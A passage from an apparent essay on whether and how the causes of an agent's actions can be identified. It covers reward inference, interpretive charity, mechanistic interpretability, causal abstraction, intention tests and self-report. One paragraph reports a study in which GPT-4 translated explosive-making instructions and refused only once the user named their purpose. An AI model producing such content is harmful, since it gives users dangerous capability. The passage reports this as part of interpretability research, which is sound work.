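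Their second theorem shows how to remove almost all of this freedom. If the observer also sees the policy of an agent with the same rewards but a different discount factor, or in a sufficiently different environment, at most one reward function fits both policies, up to an added constant that doesn't affect the agent's choices.

They tried this on a simulated problem with 10 situations and 5 actions. Given one policy, with a discount factor of 0.95, their program found rewards that reproduced the policy almost perfectly but were wrong. When they added a second policy, with a discount factor of 0.25, the program recovered the true rewards up to a constant, with errors about ten times smaller. A known deadline, such as the dog's bedtime, can also make the true rewards recoverable within one environment, because later rewards matter less as the end approaches. Kim and colleagues had proved a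 version of this for environments without chance, and Cao and colleagues extended it.

The second environment has to differ from the first in the right way, since a second house with the same two doors would add no information. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives a condition under which at least two reward functions still fit the behaviour in both environments. Even when the environments differ enough in theory, a slight difference can turn small errors in the estimated policies into large errors in the inferred rewards.

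These results also require the observer to know each agent's discount factor and how random its choices are, and to be right that both agents have the same rewards. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), which builds on the theorem, likewise assumes experts who act optimally for one shared reward. If the observer doesn't know how an agent turns its rewards into actions, the ambiguity is much larger.

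### Any reward fits any behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, divide an agent into a reward function *R* and a planner *p*. The planner turns the reward function into a policy, *p*(*R*) = *π*, and contains all the agent's skill, false beliefs and biases. The observer sees the policy and wants to recover the reward function and the planner.

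Without assumptions about the planner, any reward function fits any policy. For whatever reward one likes, there is a planner that ignores it and produces the observed behaviour anyway. Suppose an observer knows what the hiker would do in every possible situation. Armstrong and Mindermann's three simplest explanations of her behaviour would be:

| | Planner | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Rational | Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever she in fact does, 0 for anything else |
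| Anti-rational | Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever she in fact does, 0 for anything else |
| Indifferent | Follows her actual policy whatever the reward | 0 for everything |

None of the three involves the hut. Most people would say that she wants to reach the hut and plans fairly well, with some mistakes. That explanation has an opposite too. If −*p* is the planner that treats every reward as its negative, then −*p*(−*R*) = *p*(*R*), so her behaviour fits equally well with a hiker who wants to stay away from the hut but plans as if she wanted to reach it.

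Watching the hiker in more environments would not help, because if she is perverse, she would be just as perverse in all of them. Cao and colleagues assume a planner, so their results don't apply here, where the ambiguity is about which planner to assume.

The problem concerns what is inside the agent. Under all these explanations, the hiker would have gone right without the sign, since that is part of her policy. An observer can therefore know that the sign caused her to turn left without knowing what she wanted.

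The failure of behaviour to reveal an agent's reward matters most to someone who plans to act on the inferred reward, such as an engineer building a machine to give people what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann use a theorem of Everitt and colleagues to show that such a machine could do at least half as badly as the worst possible outcome, and nothing in the observed behaviour would rule this out.

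### Choosing the simplest explanation

Scientists often face several theories that fit the data and prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this does not work here. They measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it, and reason as follows:

1. Take the simplest planner and reward that fit the hiker's behaviour, whatever they are.
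2. Applying the planner to the reward gives her policy, which takes only a short extra instruction.
3. A few more instructions turn the policy into any of the three explanations in the table.

So each of the three is at most slightly more complex than the simplest explanation. By a similar argument, wanting the hut and planning fairly well is about as complex as its opposite, since two minus signs turn one into the other. Both results depend on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the intended explanation is a single character, so the proofs cover only "reasonable" languages, in which the steps above are short.

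They also conjecture, with arguments but no proof, that the intended explanation is considerably more complex than the three simple ones. To separate someone's preferences from her biases, an explanation must say exactly how strong each bias is. In one experiment, for example, thinking about the last digits of their social security number changed how much people would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about which choices are rational, and some participants in another study changed their minds after hearing arguments. An explanation has to settle all such questions, which the policy alone does not.

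A critic of the conjecture can object that even a very complex explanation can be the simplest way to produce the behaviour. If the hiker turns left because of a want and some imperfect planning, the shortest program for her policy may well describe that want and that planning. The three rivals start from the policy, so they would be slightly longer. To show otherwise, one would have to find a shorter way to produce her behaviour, not just observe that people are complicated.

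The critic can also object that the argument would prove too much, because it would apply to physics as well. A law stating that exactly this history of the universe happens, whatever the initial conditions, would "explain" that history, but few people conclude that physicists should stop preferring simple laws.

I don't think either objection deals with the opposite explanation, in which the hiker wants to avoid the hut. Under the usual version of the simplicity rule, each extra bit in a program halves its prior probability. If the two minus signs add three bits, the odds against this explanation are 8 to 1, and watching her for longer doesn't change them. Using a different programming language might change the odds or even reverse them.

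Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs "normative assumptions" about what counts as roughly rational behaviour or which rewards are likely, and that observation cannot supply them. Banning the three simple explanations by name would not be enough, because others almost as bad would take their place. The assumption that people make only random errors is too strong, but Armstrong and Mindermann see promise in starting from it and letting the planner depart from it where it doesn't fit the data. People often agree about what others want and where they go wrong, so they presumably share some assumptions of this kind already.

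There may also be nothing in the hiker's head that corresponds to a reward function. Dividing her into a planner and a reward may only be a convenient description, like Dennett's intentional stance. The two descriptions with opposite signs might then differ only in notation. Programmers often write software that minimises a loss instead of maximising a reward, and nobody takes this to mean that the software is designed to reach a high loss and fails. But this reply does not cover the line between biases and preferences, because valuing the chocolate at the price one offers differs in more than notation from being misled by the digits.

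### Interpreting a stranger

Philosophers faced a similar problem when they asked how one could understand a complete stranger. In "Radical Interpretation" (1973), Davidson imagines an interpreter who knows nothing of a speaker's language or beliefs. She can tell which sentences he accepts as true and when, but his acceptance depends on both what his words mean and what he believes. In another of Davidson's essays, a companion sees a ketch sail by and says, "Look at that handsome yawl." The two boats differ in where the smaller mast stands, so he may have mistaken its position, or he may use "yawl" to mean a ketch.

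Similarly, different pairs of beliefs and desires can explain the same action. The hiker's left turn fits a desire to reach the hut and a belief that the left path leads there, but it fits equally well with a desire to avoid the hut and a belief that the path leads somewhere else. An observer can explain an action by almost any desire if they change the assumed beliefs to match.

Davidson's answer is the principle of charity. The interpreter assumes that the speaker is mostly right about the world and mostly consistent, and works out what the speaker means on that basis. Davidson thinks this assumption can't turn out false, because a creature whose beliefs were mostly wrong and incoherent by our standards would not count as having beliefs. If he is right, the perverse hiker is not a rival hypothesis, because wanting something partly consists in tending to do what one thinks will bring it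 about.

In "Radical Interpretation" (1974), David Lewis supposes that we know every physical fact about a man called Karl and asks what Karl believes, wants and means. Two of his principles bear on action. Under the first, which he calls charity, we should attribute to Karl roughly the beliefs and desires we would have had if we had lived his life, including mistakes that anyone with his evidence would make. Under the second, the beliefs and desires we attribute to him should give him good reasons for what he does. Lewis thought that if two very different interpretations met every principle equally well, we had not yet found all the principles.

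Assuming rationality can achieve a great deal. In the 1920s Frank Ramsey showed how to separate beliefs from desires using only choices between bets. Suppose a woman would rather win a bicycle than a radio. She doesn't care whether a certain coin lands heads, and she is indifferent between these two bets:

- a bicycle if the coin lands heads and a radio if it lands tails
- a radio if the coin lands heads and a bicycle if it lands tails

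Suppose someone prefers one prize to another but doesn't care which she wins on heads and which on tails. She must then think heads and tails equally likely. If she would be just as happy with a camera for certain as with either bet, the camera's value to her is halfway between the values of the two prizes. More bets of this kind give a scale of values, which can be used to measure how likely she thinks other events are. But every step assumes that she weighs outcomes by their probability, so the method can't show that she does.

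Charity and Armstrong and Mindermann's normative assumptions both help an observer choose among explanations that fit the same behaviour, but charity can lead the observer to a rationalisation, like the story about the waterfall. Lewis's version is less likely to do this, since it requires the observer to consider how the agent came to be as it is. Neither version of charity is an obvious guide to interpreting a program whose history is nothing like a human life.

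### Looking inside

Examining the agent's internal workings would help with the indifferent explanation. A program that looks up its next move in a table differs internally from one that compares the results of possible moves, even if the two always make the same move. An engineer could change the stored goal and see whether the behaviour changed.

But she must first find the goal among the program's internal numbers, which are unlabelled. *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2018) studied a similar task, in which a program tries to learn the separate factors behind a set of images, such as an object's shape, colour and position, without being told what the factors are.

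Locatello and colleagues prove that programs cannot recover the independent factors behind their data without further assumptions about both the programs and the data. Suppose that hunger and boldness vary independently among dogs, each following a bell curve with the same spread. Two other numbers, hunger plus boldness and hunger minus boldness, describe each dog just as well. These also follow bell curves and vary independently, and they predict exactly the same observations. The theorem shows that for any set of two or more independent factors that vary continuously, whether or not they follow bell curves, infinitely many alternative sets mix all the factors together and fit the data equally well.

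They then trained more than 12,000 models, using six methods on seven sets of images, and measured how well each model had separated the true factors. The choice of method explained only 37% of the variation in scores. Method and settings together explained 59%, and the rest came from the random starting point. The researchers also could not reliably pick out the good models without knowing the true factors. When they applied settings that had worked on one set of images to another, the result was at least as good as a random choice only 59.3% of the time. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), a longer version of the study, adds that the measures sometimes differ in what counts as separating the factors.

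Locatello and colleagues suggest extra information that might help, including interaction with the world, partial labels and the order of events. For instance, feeding a dog changes its hunger but presumably not its boldness, whereas it changes both of the mixed numbers. Someone who assumes that feeding affects only one real factor can then choose between the two descriptions.

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability can intervene on a network as much as they like. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes their aim as explaining how a network transforms and combines information to produce its behaviour. They often look for a circuit, a small part of the network that produces a given behaviour. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether the field's tests lead to a single explanation. They trained networks small enough to check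 nearly every possible one.

One network, with two hidden layers of three units, computed XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. There are several ways to do this. One can check that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1, or check for each of the two cases that should give 1. The researchers looked for explanations in two ways:

- They searched for circuits that gave the right answers with the rest of the network removed, then for ways to read each unit as a logical step. They found 85 perfect circuits, with an average of 535.8 consistent readings each.
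- They took two candidate algorithms and looked for places in the network that matched their steps. To test a match, they replaced the activity of some units with their activity on a different input, and checked that the output changed as the algorithm predicted. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

As the researchers widened the hidden layers from two units to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 with the first approach and from 8 to 3,700 with the second. Preferring the simplest explanation still left more than one.

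The number of circuits is probably less troubling than it looks. If two circuits can each do the job alone, the network may have a backup, like the porter who both heard the alarm and saw the smoke. Both circuits would then be part of the cause. A stricter test would also require that the parts left out of a circuit make no difference in the intact network, and Méloux and colleagues mention work towards such a test. This does not remove the second problem, that the same units can be interpreted as steps in different algorithms.

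XOR also has only four possible inputs, so an explanation has few cases to match. When the researchers trained networks on several logical tasks at once, the number of explanations fell as tasks were added, up to about four. Much larger networks with richer behaviour may therefore have fewer possible explanations, though nobody has shown that they have only one. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

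Méloux and colleagues acknowledge the argument that an explanation need not be unique if it lets us predict and control the network. Such an explanation may be enough for an engineer who wants to fix a fault, but it doesn't meet the causal definition if another explanation gives a different cause for the same output.

### What would settle the question

More observation is enough when the rival explanations predict different behaviour in situations that the agent will meet anyway. An observer who waits until the dog's bedtime can learn whether it likes the door or the garden without intervening. Watching it for longer at other times only improves the estimate of the 75%.

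An observer has to intervene when the rival factors always occur together. In the mazes where Déletang and colleagues trained agent A, the floor always indicated where the pill was, so a longer record of the same mazes would not have shown which of the two the agent was following. Similarly, if the program with a table of moves and the program that compares results act alike in every situation, an observer can tell them apart only by looking inside and changing something.

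Some ambiguities can be resolved only by making an assumption. For example, a belief and a desire could each explain the same actions, and the same choice could come from a person's biases or her preferences. Interventions also require assumptions, since the dog's owner has to assume that feeding the dog changes its hunger and not its boldness. Observers who make different assumptions can agree about everything an agent would do and still name different causes.

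## At what level should the causes be described, and for whom?

Two observers can agree on every fact about an agent and still name different causes for its action, because they describe the agent in different terms. Suppose a delivery robot reaches the hiker's fork and turns left, as the hiker did. An engineer might say it turned because certain units in its neural network became active. A colleague might say it turned because those units represented a broken bridge. Someone waiting at the hut for a parcel would say it turned because it believed the bridge was down and had the goal of reaching the hut. All three answers can be true. The hiker's turn can be explained in similar ways, with nerve cells in place of units.

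### The threat from below

The philosopher Stephen Yablo, in *Superproportionality and Mind-Body Relations*, uses the name "the threat from below" for the worry that only the nerve cells or units cause an agent's action. He begins with Douglas, a boy in a Ray Bradbury novel who points at his town at dawn. Windows light up, clocks ring and people get out of bed, and Douglas thinks he made it all happen. But the wheels of the courthouse clock guarantee that it will strike whatever he does, so his pointing is irrelevant to the strike. By the same reasoning, Douglas's decision to point is irrelevant to the movement of his finger, because events in his brain and nerves already guarantee it.

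Yablo replies that a decision is not separate from the brain state behind it the way Douglas is separate from the clock. Suppose a pigeon has learned to peck at crimson patches. A patch's being crimson is enough to make the pigeon peck, but nobody would conclude that its being red made no difference, because being red is part of being crimson. Yablo suggests that mental states are similarly part of the physical states that accompany them. If so, the hiker's belief and her brain state can both be causes of her turn.

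### A pigeon that pecks at red

Yablo also thinks that one of them can be the better cause. The philosopher James Woodward discusses Yablo's best-known example in *Proportionality* (2021). Sophie is a pigeon who has learned to peck only at red targets. She sees a scarlet target and pecks. According to Yablo, she pecked because the target was red, not because it was scarlet. "Scarlet" is too specific because she would have pecked at any other shade of red, and "coloured" is too general because she would have ignored blue. A cause that is neither too specific nor too general is proportional to its effect.

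To make this precise, Yablo says that one possible cause screens off another if the effect would still have happened had the first occurred without the second. Red screens off scarlet, because Sophie would have pecked at a target that was red but not scarlet. A proportional cause must meet two conditions:

- None of its parts screens it off.
- It screens off anything that it is part of.

Scarlet fails the first condition, and the hiker's exact brain state probably does too. If a slightly different set of nerve cells had fired but she had still believed that the bridge was down and wanted to reach the hut, she would still have gone left. So her belief and goal are more proportional to the turn than her exact brain state is.

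The brain states that could equally well have caused an action may have nothing obvious in common except the belief or desire. Yablo borrows an example from W. V. Quine, in which a cat jumps onto a roof because it wants to be there. Many different brain states would count as that desire, and Quine doubted that even someone who knew all about cats could pick them out with a manageable anatomical description.

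These conditions compare a cause only with its parts and with the things it is part of. Yablo warns against requiring a cause to beat every other candidate. Once the hiker's brain has sent a signal to her legs, the signal would make her turn even without the belief, but this hardly shows that the belief did not cause the turn. Yablo roughly calculates that if each candidate is as likely as not to screen off another, the stricter rule has a 56% chance of eliminating both candidates when there are two, and a 98% chance of eliminating them all when there are five.

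Critics object that a causal claim can be true without being proportional. Shapiro and Sober describe a quantity *Y* that depends on *X* and is 6 whether *X* is 3 or 22. If *X* is 3, it seems true that this caused *Y* to be 6, even though *Y* would also have been 6 if *X* had been 22. Woodward agrees, and treats proportionality as a matter of degree. On his account, a causal claim can go wrong by stating a dependence that does not exist, as "coloured" does, or by omitting one that does, as "scarlet" does, but only the first error makes the claim false. This fits the robot at the fork, where all three answers were true but one may be more useful.

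It is less clear that proportionality picks out a single best level. Franklin-Hall (2016) argues in *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's Variables Problem* that Woodward's approach recommends explanations that are either too detailed or so general that they are nearly vacuous. For example, "Sophie saw something of the kind that makes her peck" covers every case in which she pecks, but it explains very little. People may also prefer explanations that leave out more than Woodward recommends. In *Going Against the Grain of Proportionality*, David Kinney and Tania Lombrozo point to people's use of explanations that discard information. They see this as in tension with Woodward's theory, since he treats people's actual practice as evidence for it.

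Proportionality does not always favour beliefs and goals either. If one faulty unit in the robot's network had jammed and sent it left whatever the sign showed and wherever it was going, an engineer should name the unit as the cause. "It believed the bridge was down" would wrongly suggest that taking down the sign would have changed the robot's route.

### Predicting with beliefs and goals

Daniel Dennett's *The Intentional Stance* (1987) gives a different reason to describe agents in terms of beliefs and goals. Dennett distinguishes three ways of predicting what a system will do. From the physical stance, an observer uses the laws of physics and the system's physical state. From the design stance, the observer assumes the system will work as it was designed or evolved to. From the intentional stance, the observer works out which beliefs and desires the system ought to have, given its situation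 and purpose, and predicts that it will act rationally on them. Someone playing against a chess program usually takes the intentional stance, because working through its code would take far too long.

For Dennett, a system has beliefs if the intentional stance reliably predicts a wide range of its behaviour. He thinks the stance captures real patterns and isn't merely convenient. He imagines Martians who can predict every movement of a stockbroker's fingers and vocal cords as he orders shares. They would miss a real pattern if they didn't see that he could have placed the same order through many other movements, with the same effect on the market. This is close to Yablo's point about scarlet and red.

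One objection is that a pattern can help an observer predict an action without causing it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Causation*, mental states that were causally isolated from a person's behaviour could not explain it. An observer taking the intentional stance can predict a chess program that looks up its moves in a table just as well as one that compares the results of possible moves. The observer attributes a wish to win to both, although only the second may contain a stored goal. A defender of Dennett can accept this difference and deny that having a goal requires storing one. But under the causal definition, the observer has to know whether the goal made a difference to the move, and successful predictions don't show that.

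### Swapping a belief between two runs

The theory of causal abstraction gives a way to test whether something described at a high level, such as a belief, is a cause. In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) point out that you can know every low-level cause in a neural network and still not understand it. A simple algorithm is easier to understand, but it may be a "just-so" story unrelated to what happens inside the network. They therefore ask when a simple causal model is a faithful simplification of a complicated one.

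Roughly, the observer matches each variable in the simple model with some part of the network's activity. The match is good if changing that activity has the effect that the simple model predicts. Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, illustrate this with a network that adds three numbers. Suppose a researcher thinks that it adds the first two, stores the result at some location, and then adds the third. She tests this as follows:

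1. She gives the network 1, 2 and 3, and it answers 6.
2. She gives it 4, 5 and 6, and records the activity at the location. If she is right, this activity represents 9.
3. She gives it 1, 2 and 3 again, but replaces the activity at the location with what she recorded.

If the researcher is right, the network will output 9 + 3 = 12. If the location stored only the first number, the output would be 4 + 2 + 3 = 9. If it stored the sum but the network never used it, the output would still be 6. One swap could give the predicted output by luck, so she has to try other inputs, and a full proof requires the prediction to hold for every input.

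Geiger and colleagues call the swap an interchange intervention. They contrast it with probing, in which researchers train a second program to read information from a network's activity. A probe might find the sum at a location that has no effect on the answer, so probing alone cannot show that the network uses that information.

The same test could be applied to the robot's belief. Suppose an engineer thinks that a certain pattern of activity is the robot's belief about the bridge, and that the robot goes left only if it believes the bridge is down and wants to reach the hut. She records two runs and copies the pattern from the second into the first:

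| | Warning sign | Goal | Robot turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run 1 | No | Reach the hut | Right |
| Run 2 | Yes | Photograph the broken bridge | Right |
| Run 1 with the pattern from run 2 | No | Reach the hut | Left, if the pattern is the belief |

In the third row, the robot should have the belief from run 2 and the goal from run 1, which together make it go left. If the pattern were instead its decision to go right, copying it would change nothing, because the robot went right in both original runs. A left turn would therefore be strong evidence that the pattern works as a belief.

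This answers the objection to the intentional stance for any agent that passes such tests. If an engineer can set the belief and the robot's actions change as the high-level model predicts, the belief is as much a cause of the turn as the sign is. A program that looks up its moves in a table would fail the corresponding test for a goal, because it has no stored goal to copy. Nobody can make this swap in the hiker's brain, so evidence about her has to come from changing what she sees or is told.

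Geiger, Lu and colleagues also tried the method on networks that classify how two sentences are related. For example, "every baker eats no bread" contradicts "no angry baker eats no bread". A network based on BERT, a language model from 2018, classified 88% of the test pairs correctly, compared with 46% for an older type of network. A model from logic solves the task by finding how matching phrases in the two sentences are related and combining the results. In the swapping tests, the BERT network partly followed this procedure and the older type did not.

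Matches are usually partial. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) says research on large networks aims for approximate causal abstraction, which relaxes the criteria for a match. Researchers can then report how often the swaps give the predicted answer. A high-level cause found this way may hold for most actions but fail for the one an observer wants to explain. Méloux and colleagues also found that the same network can match more than one algorithm.

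### What counts as an explanation of a network

Two explanations can predict the same outputs but describe different steps in between. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) therefore distinguish two kinds of faithfulness. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the network. It is explanatorily faithful to the extent that its intermediate steps also match the network's activity, layer by layer.

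Suppose someone says that the adding network adds the last two numbers first. This description gives the right answer for every input, so it is behaviourally faithful. But it is not explanatorily faithful, because for 1, 2 and 3 it predicts an intermediate result of 5, whereas the network computes 3.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi require an explanation in mechanistic interpretability to be about the network itself, refer to things that really exist in it, give the causal steps that lead to its behaviour, and be falsifiable. These requirements exclude explanations that are only useful for prediction, as those from the intentional stance can be.

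They also link understanding to compression. An explanation should be shorter than the behaviour it explains and should use regularities in that behaviour, as an equation does when it replaces a long record of a pendulum's positions. Brevity alone is not enough, because compressing a data file doesn't generally make it easier to understand. A complete record of the network's activity also fails as an explanation, because it leaves the reader to find every regularity.

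Whether suitable explanations exist is an open question. Ayonrinde and Jaburi conjecture that people can understand the algorithms by which networks generalise to new cases, which they call the "Principle of Explanatory Optimism". They argue that mechanistic interpretability can succeed only if this is true. If it is false for some agent, that agent's actions could have definite causes, at a level above single units, that no human could understand. Under the causal definition, those actions would not be interpretable to us, even if nothing about the agent were hidden.

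### What the agent was trying to bring about

An explanation in terms of goals should distinguish what an agent aimed at from side effects it merely foresaw. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) defines this difference within a causal model of the agent's decision. The model contains the agent's options, their possible outcomes, and a utility, a number for how good the outcome is for the agent.

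Their basic idea is that an agent intended an outcome if guaranteeing it would have removed the agent's reason for acting. In the simplest case, an agent that did *a* intended outcome *o* if there is some alternative *a*′ such that:

*U*(*a*) ≤ *U*(*a*′ with *o* guaranteed)

Here *U* is expected utility. In one of their examples, Bob burns down his garage to collect the insurance, and the fire also destroys Alice's car. Suppose the insurance pays 50,000 and the garage is worth 20,000 to him. Burning it brings him 30,000, and leaving it alone brings nothing.

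- If the insurance were certain to pay anyway, leaving the garage alone would bring him 50,000. This is better than 30,000, so he intended to collect the insurance.
- If Alice's car were certain to be destroyed anyway, leaving the garage alone would still bring nothing. He did not intend to destroy the car, even if he knew he would.

The full definition also covers agents with several reasons. Alice gives to charity because she wants to help people, look generous and get a tax deduction, and no single benefit would be enough to make her give. Ward and colleagues therefore allow the guarantee to cover several outcomes at once, as long as none is superfluous. Alice intends all three benefits, but she does not intend to receive the charity's newsletter. An agent can also intend the means to an outcome. A robot that fetches coffee intends to get the beans, since it would skip that step if it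 already had them.

Intention depends on the agent's own model of the world. Suppose Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him, and is so nervous that he loses control of the car and kills a pedestrian, who happens to be his uncle. Louis did not know the pedestrian was his uncle, so in his model, running over the pedestrian does not help to kill his uncle. Under the definition, he therefore did not intend to kill his uncle in this way. Ward and colleagues prove that if an agent intentionally causes an outcome, its decision is an actual cause of that outcome in the agent's own model.

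An observer usually can't inspect an agent's model of the world, so Ward and colleagues also give a behavioural test. The observer guarantees an outcome and watches whether the agent changes its behaviour. The test agrees with their main definition if the agent always responds optimally to changes and changes its behaviour only when it gains something by doing so.

They apply the test to programs that other researchers had trained to play CoinRun, a video game in which the player collects a coin. One program had trained only on levels with the coin at the far right. When researchers put the coin directly in front of the program, it still ran to the end of the level. Getting the coin was therefore not a sufficient reason for its behaviour. Another program, trained with the coin in many different places, went for the coin instead, so it passes the test for intending to get it.

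The test is harder to apply to language models. Ward and colleagues asked OpenAI's 2023 model GPT-4 whether someone who might be having a heart attack should chew aspirin. It told the user to call for help. When they added that an ambulance was on its way, it recommended the aspirin. The test implies that GPT-4 intended to get the user to seek help. But GPT-4 also translated French instructions for making an explosive, then refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Taken at face value, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives.

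Ward and colleagues offer two other explanations. Naming the explosive may have made GPT-4 recognise what the instructions were for, or it may have made avoiding harm weigh more heavily against being helpful. Under either explanation, the added sentence would have changed something besides the outcome it was meant to guarantee. The sentence about the ambulance might also have changed how GPT-4 understood the question. The demonstrations used single prompts, and Ward and colleagues say it is unclear how far language models are agents of the kind their definition assumes.

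### A log of beliefs and goals

In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher David Chalmers proposes looking for beliefs and goals inside AI systems. He argues that an observer needs to identify both a proposition and the system's attitude to it. Knowing only that the concepts *kill* and *humans* are active doesn't show whether the system is representing that it should kill humans or that it shouldn't. Even a complete proposition, such as that there will be a war, leaves open whether the system expects a war or wants one.

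Chalmers challenges researchers to build a "thought logger" that records a system's most important attitudes as it runs. For a chess program, the log might show a goal of winning, a judgement that moving the queen to a certain square will win with probability 0.8, a new goal of moving it there, and then the move. An extended log would also link each attitude to the earlier ones that helped produce it, and would list the mechanisms responsible. Those links would bring it close to what the causal definition requires.

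Existing methods cover parts of this. In one study that Chalmers discusses, researchers found activity in a language model that contributed to its answer that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris. They altered the model so that it answered "Rome", and it then also told people who wanted to see the tower to fly to Rome. This looks like a change of belief, though a narrower one than a person's would be, because the altered model did not continue "Rome has a tower called" with "the Eiffel Tower".

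In another study, researchers trained a network to play the board game Othello and used probes to read the state of the board from its activity. When they changed the activity representing a black piece so that it represented a white one, the network made moves that suited the changed board, which shows that it used the information. Both studies concern beliefs, and Chalmers finds it much less obvious how to extend such methods to goals.

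Some people object that AI systems have no minds and so no beliefs. Chalmers replies that researchers can use broader notions that don't require a mind, under which even a thermostat represents the temperature and has a target. Others object that one can predict everything a program does from its algorithm. Chalmers accepts this, but thinks such a prediction would be hard for people to follow and would not tell them why the system acted. He thinks most things have several good explanations, and doesn't claim that beliefs and goals give the only one.

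### Which causes people pick out

Even at one level of description, people settle for one or two causes, and Miller's survey reports that they tend to favour whatever was unusual or deliberate. In a 1982 study, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky used two versions of a story in which a man died in the same car crash on his way home, and asked people how his family might complete the thought "if only". When the story said he had taken an unusual route, people mostly changed the route. When it said he had left work unusually early, only about a quarter changed the time, but that was still about twice as many as changed the route.

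Similarly, someone who walks in the hills every week will probably explain the hiker's turn by the sign, since most hikers want to reach a hut and few bridges are down. Someone who knows that the bridge has been down for years may mention the hiker's goal instead. Neither is wrong, but an observer who hears only one answer may not know what would happen if the other factor changed.

In *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020), Madumal and colleagues tested whether causal explanations help people understand programs that play StarCraft II, a strategy game in which players construct buildings, train soldiers and attack each other. Their explanations used a graph of how the agent's actions lead to results in the game. They compared these with explanations that related actions to the state of the game. They reported that people predicted the agent's next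 action better with the causal explanations, and also found those explanations better.

That follow-up paper also looked at how people themselves explain such agents. Thirty participants watched programs play StarCraft II. A third received no explanations, a third received explanations based on the state of the game, and a third received causal explanations. Over eight rounds, each participant predicted what an agent would do next and then explained its behaviour in their own words.

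The 240 resulting explanations often mentioned causes, but they most often referred to a later action that the current one made possible. For example, one participant wrote that the player would train soldiers right away so it could attack. Psychologists call this sequence an opportunity chain, in which one event enables another that produces the result. The researchers built explanations that named the later action and tested them with 90 people in three scenarios: a fight, a search and rescue mission, and a building task done with the agent. These explanations did better than two alternatives.

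These results show that the form of an explanation affects what people can do with it. They are weaker evidence that anyone identified what caused the agent's choices. A graph of the game shows what an action is good for, which may not be why the program chose it. A program might build barracks early because doing so had led to wins in training, without representing the attack that would follow. People who wrongly believed it was planning an attack could still predict its moves.

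The game also provides a short list of things an explanation can mention, such as soldiers and buildings. AI agents in 2026 write software, search the web and work with other agents, and nobody has a complete list of the factors that might influence what they do. So it is hard to say whether a causal explanation of one of their actions would help people as much.

### When nobody needs to know why

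In *Against Interpretability*, Maya Krishnan questions whether people should demand interpretability at all. She argues that the word has no precise meaning when applied to algorithms, so nobody can tell whether a technical method provides it. She also argues that people usually want interpretability for the sake of something else, such as justified decisions or freedom from discrimination. If there are other ways to achieve these, treating interpretability as the problem rules out good solutions. For example, a hospital can have good reason to trust a test that has proved accurate on thousands of patients, even if nobody knows how it works.

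The causal definition partly answers the first argument. It makes "interpretable" precise enough that an observer can be wrong about what caused an action, though she still has to say which level she is describing and what she wants to know.

Krishnan's second argument is right about many cases. If a bank wants to know whether its program rejects more applicants from one group than from another, it can count the rejections. However, an applicant may want to know whether the program rejected *her* because of her race. The bank could change her race in the application, along with anything that reveals it, and run the program again. It would not need to examine the program's inner workings, so Krishnan could regard this as another way of solving the problem. But under the causal definition, the bank would be interpreting the decision, because it would be finding out whether her race caused it.

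A record of good results also doesn't show that they will continue when circumstances change. The CoinRun program that ran to the right would have passed any test in which the coin was at the end of the level. Its users needed to know that it was not aiming for the coin, though they didn't need to know about its units. Krishnan could correctly reply that testing it on more varied levels would have revealed the problem, but someone first had to suspect that the coin's position mattered.

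## Can an agent report the causes of its own actions?

The simplest way to find out why the hiker went left is to ask her. Many AI systems also write out reasons for what they do, often before they do it. Three questions about such reports are easy to confuse:

- Is the report sincere? It is if the agent gives the reasons it takes itself to have had.
- Is it accurate? It is if those reasons really caused the action.
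- If the agent put its reasons into words before acting, did the words themselves help to cause the action?

The hiker may sincerely say that she turned left for the waterfall when she actually turned because of the sign. Or she may mutter "the bridge is down" just after deciding to turn. That remark is accurate, but it came too late to affect her choice.

### Four identical pairs of stockings

Nisbett and Wilson (1977) argue in *Telling More Than We Can Know* that people have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgements and choices. In one of their studies, 52 shoppers looked at a row of four identical pairs of nylon stockings, said which was the best quality and explained why. Shoppers chose the right-most pair almost four times as often as the left-most, but none mentioned its position. When the researchers asked whether the position could have influenced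 them, nearly all the shoppers denied it.

A shopper who praised the knit may have been right about why she liked that pair, but the knit can't explain why she preferred it to three others with the same knit. Nisbett and Wilson suggest that shoppers may have habitually looked around before choosing, which would favour whatever they saw last. They also admit that some people may have denied the effect to avoid looking foolish. The ratio describes the whole group, so it shows that position influenced some of the choices but not which ones. We therefore can't say that any particular shopper was wrong to deny that position affected her choice.

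Nisbett and Wilson also discuss a 1931 experiment by Norman Maier, who asked people to tie together two hanging cords that were too far apart to reach at once. When someone had been stuck for several minutes, Maier casually set one of the cords moving. Typically within 45 seconds, the person tied a weight to a cord and swung it like a pendulum. Even after persistent questioning, fewer than a third mentioned the moving cord as a hint. Some participants had first seen Maier twirl a weight on a cord, a hint he had found to be no help. All of these participants said that the twirling weight had helped them and the moving cord had not.

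According to Nisbett and Wilson, people explain their behaviour by judging what would plausibly cause it, much as an outsider would. Nisbett and Nancy Bellows tested this with a job application. Participants read about a woman and judged her in four ways. The researchers varied five facts, such as whether she had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk, and asked participants how each fact had affected their judgements. Other people, who had not read the application, guessed what the effects would be. The table gives correlations:

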